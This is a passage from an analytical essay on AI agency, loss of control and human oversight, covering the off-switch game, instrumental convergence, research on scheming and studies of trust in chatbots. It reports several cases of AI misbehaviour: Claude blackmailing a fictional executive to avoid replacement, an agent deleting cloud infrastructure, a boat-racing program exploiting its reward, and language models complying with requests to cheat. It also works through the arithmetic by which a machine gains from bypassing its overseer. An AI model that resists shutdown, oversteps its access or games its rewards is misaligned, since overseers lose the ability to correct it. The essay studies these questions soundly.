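Larger models fitted this pattern better. Random answers would form a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems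 have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

The answers may depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues accept that the judgements of both people and models vary with framing, so they put each pair of outcomes to the model in both orders and pool the answers. If a model always picks the option labelled A, the pooled result is 50% for each outcome, which counts as indifference. This is a sensible way to remove a bias towards one position, but a user asks a question in only one order and gets the answer that order produces. Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, so wording is less of a concern for them. Even so, these are mostly preferences that the models stated, and a model with access to tools might act differently.

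Consistency is also weaker evidence of a mind than it seems. The Finnish credit score could never produce a cycle, because it ranked every applicant by a single number, yet nobody would say it valued anything. People contradict themselves and respond to framing, so a model with almost no cycles may be less like a person in this respect. Another result looks more human. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. People tend to discount the future this way too, but GPT-4o could have picked up the pattern from human writing.

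### A comparison with research on ape language

Some researchers claim to have found early signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They want research on scheming to avoid these mistakes.

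The best-known animal from that period was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned to make signs. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, at first thought that Nim was forming sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to prompts from his teachers and often copying them. A dramatic transcript from a language model raises a similar doubt, because researchers wrote the scenario and may have supplied the plot. The blackmail experiments with Claude were better evidence than an anecdote, because the researchers counted how often the model resorted to blackmail and changed that rate by steering it. But the rates apply only to scenarios that someone had written.

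Kenton's definition could supply some of the missing theory. If a model hides its actions to avoid correction, it should hide them less when it learns that hiding no longer works or that nobody intends to correct it. If it keeps hiding them anyway, it may be repeating a pattern from its training. A poor method can produce striking stories of scheming whether or not models scheme, so the comparison with apes does not show that they never do.

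### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid it could see in full, and compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the task and not to the look of particular grids.

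They then added a locked door and a key. The model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The fall from 100% to 17% is the kind of adaptation that Kenton's definition requires. The remaining 17% is harder to explain by the goal the model had been given. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

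Arghal and colleagues point out two problems with judging a model's goals by its behaviour alone. A model that fails to reach a goal may be pursuing it but lack the ability, and a model with unwanted goals may behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. Everitt and colleagues, whose 2025 work they discuss, address the first problem by measuring goal-directedness relative to the model's abilities. To address the second, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations. From these they recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is useful evidence that the model used a representation of its surroundings, though a small grid is much easier to decode than a plan to deceive someone.

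### What a test of human-likeness would need

A mouse, a firm and a triangle on a grid can all pass a test for agency, so passing cannot show that a system is human-like. Dennett made much the same point with imaginary creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection had shaped them, we could predict their behaviour from their needs and perceptions, even if they shared none of our hopes or pleasures. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to them. Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes two notions of agency that Wooldridge and Jennings set out in 1995. The weak notion required autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, and the stronger one added human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

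A test of human-likeness would have to use situations where a person and an efficient goal-seeker would act differently. On an open grid with one goal, both go straight to it, so a system that does the same could resemble either. The useless key is more informative, because a person might well pick it up just in case. To find out whether 17% is a human-like rate, researchers would need to give the same grids to people. They could then add a third description to Orseau's comparison, based on how people with the same goal behave, and see whether it predicts the model's moves better than the device and agent descriptions do.

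The tasks would also have to be new. A language model has probably read about the famous experiments on human judgement, so it could reproduce the usual human mistakes without making them for human reasons. A human-like mind also includes a character, so the researchers would need to check whether the same beliefs and aims explain what the system does in different jobs, over long periods and under different instructions. The persona selection model predicts that they often will when a chatbot is in its usual character, though a single instruction can replace that character.

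McCarthy advised ascribing mental qualities one at a time, since the machines he knew had "little minds" that differed from one another. A system might discount the future as people do, be unaffected by framing that misleads most people, and have nothing like fear. A single score for human-likeness would hide these differences, each of which someone deciding what to delegate needs to know about.

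## If AI is not human-like, does control stay with people or can it still be lost?

People who agree that AI is not human-like still draw opposite conclusions about who will control it. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks that people stay in charge of a machine that has no wishes of its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also assumes that a machine has no built-in instinct to survive, but shows that it could still have a reason to disable its off switch. The dispute is about whether people could stop a machine from pursuing a goal they gave it if they had chosen that goal badly.

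### Machines that want nothing

Mueller's essay for the Internet Governance Project answers the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared the development of AI to a meteorite heading for Earth and asked what would happen once machines outsmarted people at every task. Mueller replies that people decide which tasks AI performs. In his view, only living things have preferences of their own, and better calculation does not bring a machine closer to life, so it has no values until somebody tells it what to value and how much. To act against its program, a machine would need to find its own energy and materials, program itself, reproduce and have a survival instinct. He thinks we are no closer than we were in 1950 to programs that can build what they need to exist. For now, people supply everything a computer runs on, and it has an on-off switch.

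According to a UN report Mueller cites, autonomous drones used in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data link to their operators. Mueller argues that people still had control, because they built the drones and wrote the target profile. He compares a drone that kills people unintentionally to a train or car that gets out of control. The comparison is fair, but it counts against his conclusion, because a driver whose brakes have failed cannot stop the train, even if he is responsible for it. Mueller gives good reasons for blaming people for what their machines do, but those reasons do not show that people can correct or stop a machine once it is running.

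Mueller is more convincing about larger systems. Markets, laws and bureaucracies coordinate millions of people although nobody directs the result, much like the platforms Cristianini calls social machines. Governments try to adjust the results through public policy, which is indirect and depends on imperfect knowledge and political bargaining. Mueller thinks digital technology extends the reach of organisations and markets but does little to improve policy. If he is right, people could lose influence over markets and bureaucracies even if no machine has a purpose of its own. He mostly leaves this possibility aside.

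### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not deny that machines may become very capable, and their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to build products around new methods and then change how they work.

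Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as a causal chain in which greater capability gives a system more power, meaning the ability to modify its environment, and enough power takes control away from people. Those who fear superintelligence expect capable systems to gain power, so they try to align the systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining that power. For example, a company that lets an AI system prepare payments but not send them has less need to know what the system would do with the money.

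They do not think a person should approve every action, because that would remove most of the benefit of automation. The person would either end up approving actions without checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Under the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when some measure passes a safe limit, as in share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Designers can also make actions reversible. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part, and people control the system as a whole. These methods are a good reply to Yampolskiy's complaint that people are too slow to intervene, as long as somebody can set the limits in advance.

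The argument also relies on organisations testing a system before they give it much responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot whose owners ask it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions.

The evidence that organisations behave this way is mixed. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did best, while Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. But a tool for detecting sepsis from Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow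 to adopt complex models, although hospitals were using this one before anybody had found the fault.

Chin and colleagues report a later failure. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of over 13 hours. Somebody had given the agent enough access to do that, contrary to the principle of least privilege. The service recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect after such a failure.

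They acknowledge that social media is a harder case for their argument. Harm from a feed is difficult to trace to the product, so market pressure did not make companies fix it, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

Later events have not changed their minds. When GPT-5 brought the essay new attention, they found it "strange" that a single product could shift readers' views of where AI was heading, according to 4o4 AI's *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*. In a conversation with Mounk, Narayanan again argued that change would take decades rather than months, and the two discussed whether human accountability can survive AI agents in the workplace. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular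 mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it false. Her more serious objection is that people urgently need technical progress on alignment, and that need does not depend on machines resembling us.

### The purpose put into the machine

The opposing argument starts from something Mueller accepts, that people set a machine's objective. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine after starting it, they need to be sure the purpose they gave it is what they really want. On this argument, people could lose control of a machine that simply carries out its instructions, without misunderstanding or resenting anybody.

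The danger described in the warning is greatest when a machine has the wrong purpose and nobody can interfere. The American hospital software had the wrong purpose, because it predicted costs instead of needs, but its manufacturer could try a different target once researchers had found the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because the owners of their robot can switch it off. Their case would be weaker if the machine's own actions could take that ability away.

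### Why staying on helps with most goals

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report, Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a machine indifferent to its own survival would have a reason to preserve itself. They quote a short version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of their co-authors, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the point, arguing that machines built for unrelated purposes might all seek money, computing power and protection against changes to their goals, because these would help with many different tasks.

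In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for an idealised decision-maker. Suppose, for example, that a machine can end up in any of four states. In one it is off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. If each state gets a random score from the same distribution, each is equally likely to score highest. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of the possible goals, and staying on is better for the other three quarters. If staying on led to 99 possible states, it would be better for 99% of goals. This happens because most of the possible states require the machine to be on, and doesn't depend on the machine valuing its own existence.

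The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats a wide range of goals evenly, but developers choose goals and training favours some over others. A developer who rewards a program for finishing a job and then stopping has chosen a goal for which shutdown is best. The theorem also describes the best possible course of action, which a real system may never find. And a machine could keep its options open harmlessly, for instance by waiting. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a goal-seeking machine will be indifferent to being shut down, but it doesn't give the probability that a real system will resist.

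Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk from a power-seeking machine may be zero, and they think research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

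A system that behaved well in tests but badly after gaining power would make such research harder. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals. They also say that how much this helps depends on how well developers can interpret what they find.

### The off-switch game

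An obvious remedy is to build machines that accept shutdown. Soares and colleagues tried this in 2015 by changing a machine's utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produced at best a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tried making the machine unsure of what people want.

In the off-switch game, a machine aims to do what is best for a particular person but does not know how good its planned action would be for her. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the person knows it.

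Suppose the action is worth +50 to her with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, and shutdown is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10

If the machine waits, she allows a good action and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30

Waiting beats the next best option by 20. The machine leaves the switch alone because her choice depends on information it lacks. A random power cut would not provide that information. If lightning shut the machine down 40% of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from acting at once.

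People also make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 50 − 0.4 × *e* × 50 = 30 − 50*e*

This is 25 when *e* is 0.1 but only 10 when *e* is 0.4, which is no better than acting at once. A machine that always acted would be wrong 40% of the time, so it gains from asking her only if she is wrong less often than that.

The machine's confidence therefore matters as much as her judgement. If it assigns a probability *p* of at least 0.5 to the action being good, its expected gain from waiting rather than acting at once is 50 × (1 − *p* − *e*). At *p* = 0.95, bypassing a person who errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1) raises the machine's expected payoff by 2.5. If the machine is certain that the action is good, waiting lowers its expected payoff unless the person never errs, in which case waiting makes no difference.

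The machine may be overconfident. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. It will then bypass the person who errs one time in ten, even though its only aim is to serve her. Acting is worth 10 to her on average, while waiting would have been worth 25, so she is worse off by 15.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, so that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 25, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when the stakes are 50 and about 45% of the time when they are 5. The model is plausible for an attentive adult, but some people cannot judge the stakes at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible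 to show the child a big red off switch.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. It would then be too uncertain about people's preferences to choose useful actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. Their model also covers only one decision, with the person as the machine's only source of information. They point out that a machine with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

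### If a trained network maximises nothing

The arguments about useful subgoals and the off-switch game both assume an optimiser, but a trained network is not necessarily one. A chatbot that was rewarded in training for helpful replies may produce such replies without working out how to earn more reward. If it does not maximise anything, a theorem about maximisers gives no reason to think it will protect its off switch.

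This is a strong objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it gives no reason to expect obedience. The reassuring result of the off-switch game also holds only for a maximiser that is trying to serve the person who holds the switch. Even a system that is not a maximiser in general could avoid shutdown in one situation if it planned the steps of a task and treated shutdown as an obstacle.

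Some behaviour may not come from this kind of planning. Claude blackmailed the fictional executive who was about to replace it more often when researchers strengthened its representation of "desperate", so its behaviour looks more like that of a desperate character in a story than the result of an expected-value calculation. The person trying to replace it would face the same problem whichever explanation is right.

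Narayanan and Kapoor think the riskiest design is reinforcement learning that pursues a single objective over a long period. They describe a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations, and the boat example supports this because the program's behavior was useless for racing but harmless. But they wrote this in April 2025, and it would be less reassuring if developers made such agents effective before learning to specify the objectives correctly.

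### Losing control without any machine gaining it

People can also lose control through a series of delegations that are each reasonable. For example, a lender might automate loan approvals because a model predicts defaults better than its staff. A year later, it might have one language model answer appeals, and then have another summarise complaints for the directors. Each system saves money and does well in tests. But by then the loan officers have left, and most of what the directors know about their own lending comes from the systems they are supposed to supervise. They can still switch any of these systems off, but they have nobody to do the work afterwards.

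Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, and that this can happen with AI far short of superintelligence. By their definition, anything that stops people from setting or achieving goals reduces their control. For example, fake evidence generated with AI can overwhelm a court even though no AI is trying to run it. People's decision-making skills can also decline after long use of AI.

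Programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce an absurd result together. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems responded to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Neither seller wanted this, since nobody would buy the book at that price.

People can delegate details and still control what matters. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. But lower-level failures can add up. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The ship's designers could work out that limit beforehand, whereas an organisation that keeps delegating decisions may not know how many more it can hand over before it can no longer take them back.

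*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. In Chin and colleagues' summary, incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to drift away from human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". One reason to take this seriously is that institutions currently need people. A government that relies on income tax has an interest in keeping its citizens healthy and employed. If it could raise the same money from automated companies, that interest would be weaker, even if no official or machine wished anyone harm. The paper proposes measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from having too much, and strengthening the influence people still have.

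The two sides are closer here than they are on rogue machines. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality and concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Mueller also tells readers to look for the humans behind the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these harms would threaten human existence, and they expect market forces to keep people involved, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That may be true of systems that fail visibly, but the argument is weaker for systems that work well, which people have the most reason to delegate to.

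The argument that people could lose control gradually is hard to test. Chin and colleagues can only list failures that somebody noticed, and many of these did limited damage. These cases do not show that ordinary delegations add up to a loss that a society cannot reverse, and it is unclear what could show this before it happened. Researchers can more easily study a smaller part of the problem, such as whether people really check a machine's output when that is their job.

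An off switch, or a law about one, would do little to prevent this kind of loss. MINT Research (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene if, outside structured testing, a system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealed behaviour that evades monitoring. The department could also intervene if a system's unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would initially apply to providers that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and operate a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. It probably wouldn't cover a lender that had handed over its decisions one by one, even if none of its staff could take those decisions back.

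## Do people oversee a machine better when it is described as a machine?

An off switch helps only if somebody notices a reason to use it. Critics of human terms say that verbs like "thinks" and "knows" make people less likely to notice, because people trust a machine too much once they see it as a kind of person. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, writing in the Los Angeles Times, argues that people tend to trust a chatbot that sounds confident and human, and that companies profit from that trust. He advises users to ask "How was that generated?" instead of "Why did you say that?" *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which collects such proposals, includes one from 1993 in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommended replacing "think" and "understand" with "process", "compute", "retrieve" and similar verbs.

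The argument holds only if human terms make people believe that a system is more human-like, this belief raises their trust, and the extra trust makes them check less. Mizrahi supports the argument with studies in which people followed wrong AI advice. Those studies show that people defer to machines, but they might have deferred just as much if everyone had called the system a machine. To test the critics' claim, researchers have to change the description and keep everything else the same.

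News writers also use mental verbs less than the complaints suggest. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) describes a study by Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two colleagues, who searched more than 20 billion words of online news from 20 countries. The most common mental verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, and with "ChatGPT" it was "knows", which appeared only 32 times. Many of these uses were harmless. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like saying a car needs petrol, although "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing AI as human. The study covers only news, and people may get more of their impression of AI from chatbots that call themselves "I".

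### Changing the words

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of wording. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two systems for legal advice, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like terms and one in technical terms. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from every pair described in human-like terms and the other in technical terms. Participants then chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they expected to give users better results, or both.

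If wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like pitch half the time. They did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust and 2,529 of 4,968 choices about results. Both are 51%, which is not significantly different from half. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more if each person's choices are correlated, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

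Preferences did differ for some products. In the first of two rounds, participants chose the human-like pitch 57% of the time for recommender systems but only 43% of the time for drones. The drone result disappeared in the second round, when Inie and colleagues used a different type of human-like term. Participants often explained their choices by what could go wrong. One, for example, would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. But the experiment measured first impressions, since nobody used the products, and some participants distrusted both options and chose the one they distrusted less.

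Longer descriptions have clearer effects on belief. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another as tools for certain tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions. In the first experiment, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else.

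However, the description that made the models seem most human-like produced the lowest trust, the reverse of what the critics expect. People given that description rated their trust in what language models write at 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.77 for people who had watched the tool video.

Chen and colleagues then tested what people do. In August 2025, 604 new participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, each after reading a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference (75.1% for the machine video, 74.4% for the tool video, 76.6% for the companion video and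 75.8% for no video).

The machine video had one useful effect. Its viewers agreed with only 57% of self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole, but agreed with consistent answers as often as other participants did. This gives the critics some support, because noticing a contradiction requires careful reading. But half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting them is not the same as catching errors. Participants agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong (80%) as when it was right (71%), possibly because they already held mistaken beliefs about the topics.

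### Describing a system as autonomous or as having feelings

A description can greatly change what people believe about a system without much changing what they want done about it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its sums. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, or that it was both.

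In the first experiment, which had 254 participants, the autonomous version raised ratings of Corion's mind by 1.47 standard deviations, a very large effect, but raised the belief that AI is harmful by only 0.28. In the second, with 256 participants, the sentient version raised ratings of mind by 2.14 standard deviations and perceived harm by 0.32. In the two larger experiments that followed, autonomy again raised perceived harm slightly, but sentience did not. Autonomy did not change support for bans on advanced AI in any experiment, and the effect of sentience on that support varied between experiments.

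Pauketat and colleagues did not measure trust or checking, but they found that participants who learned only that Corion was autonomous also rated it as much more sentient. Manual writers who warn users that a system acts on its own may therefore need to add that this does not mean it has feelings.

### Changing the chatbot

Companies can also make a chatbot behave more or less like a human, whatever it is called. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like one had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

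Participants rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They then played a trust game with a financial incentive, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2. But people sent the human-like version more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the design did not make the chatbot seem more competent.

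Opposite reactions may cancel out in the average. Human-like features raised reported trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants, though only about 100 people per country used each version. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, but the more important limitation is that the chats were about food, which gave people little to check.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. One group used a neutral chatbot. The other used a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Everyone had a web search button they could use to check the chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

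People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with the neutral one's. Of the results that favour the critics, this one bears most directly on oversight, although it concerns a chatbot's tone and not how other people describe it. Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others checked none.

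People who checked the chatbot's answers against a second AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who checked them with ordinary web search did not. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search may often have seemed to confirm the mistake.

The results of these two experiments are compatible. A person may say she trusts a friendly chatbot no more than a plain one, and be no more willing to risk points on it, but still accept a particular wrong answer because it came with encouragement.

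Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that human-likeness, trust and reliance are only loosely connected. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot that gave investment advice, ranging from "bot#15789" with a picture of a computer to "David" with a photograph. The design accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the chatbot. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) measured people's general tendency to see human traits in things. People with a stronger tendency had slightly more trust in a model that used standard American English (correlations of about 0.13 in two groups), but they did not rely on it more (0.02 and −0.04).

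Reminding users that they are talking to a machine seems to lower trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked a chatbot less and had less confidence in it when it mentioned being an AI. They also had less confidence in it when it claimed to have a relationship with the user, so human-like talk can lower trust as well.

A chatbot can also mislead people without sounding human. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that empathy and pleasantries can make a system seem more competent, but it gives equal weight to the problem of certainty. Readers take plain statements as confident, so a model that never writes "I'm not sure" may seem more reliable than it is. Replacing "I think the answer is 2009" with "Answer: 2009" would follow Shneiderman's advice but could make this problem worse.

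### People also misjudge plain machines

Psychologists studied automation bias long before chatbots. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid, which had no name or personality and was usually right. They missed about four in ten of the events the aid failed to report, while students without the aid caught nearly all of them.

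Experts also follow wrong advice from machines. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions misled experts even though a category on a screen is about as machine-like as advice can be.

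Other people trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five studies, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst's team later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

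In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice, for example about the weight of a person in a photograph, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. People relied more on the advice when the label said "algorithm", moving their own estimates further towards it. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

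A 2025 review by Xin Qin and colleagues, which combined 163 studies, helps explain how both effects can occur. People tended to prefer AI to a person when they thought it was more capable at the task and the task did not call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tended to prefer the person. On this account, calling a system a machine raises people's trust in it for tasks like arithmetic and lowers their trust in it for tasks like psychotherapy. Each change helps people oversee the machine only if it matches how good the machine actually is at the task.

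### Delegation and dishonesty

Overseers not only check a machine's answers but also tell it what to do, and how they do this can affect their own honesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which participants privately saw a die roll and earned one cent for each point reported. Someone who rolled a two and reported a six earned four extra cents.

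In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported ten die rolls themselves, and others gave a machine instructions for reporting them. A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
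| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how easily people could avoid admitting to themselves that they were cheating. Writing "if the roll is two, report six" spells out a lie, while turning a dial towards profit only expresses a preference. The dial was a strict test, because moving it even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating to some degree, but the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers the machines reported.

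A third study compared machines with people directly. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Knowing that the recipient was a machine made no clear difference, whereas the form of the instructions had made a large one. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the people refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. The most effective safeguard was adding a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's message, which works only if somebody has foreseen what the user might ask for.

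Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation in a group game when people delegated to artificial agents. It also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times more when dealing with a machine than with a person. The task and the form of delegation seem to matter a good deal, so a manager learns little from a general rule about "machines". A more useful fact is that an employee who can set only a target, such as higher profit, never has to write down how the system should reach it.

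### Would knowing better help?

Macrine (2026) proposes that learning how chatbots work would not be enough to stop people from over-trusting them. Her "Embodied Hijack" hypothesis starts from the fact that fluent conversation used to come only from people. She argues that our brains still treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a living, vulnerable agent, even when we know there is no mind behind it. She compares this to an accurate prediction system meeting a new kind of case, and does not consider it foolish.

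She did not test this hypothesis with an experiment, but it predicts that whether people react to a system as they would to a person should depend on the signals it gives, such as fluency and timing, and not on what they believe it is. If so, redesigning a chatbot would affect those reactions more than describing it differently or teaching people how it works.

In a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told everyone that they were talking to an AI chatbot, and 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. When participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet 75% had called it conscious on a questionnaire that included the word, which suggests that such ratings depend partly on the question.

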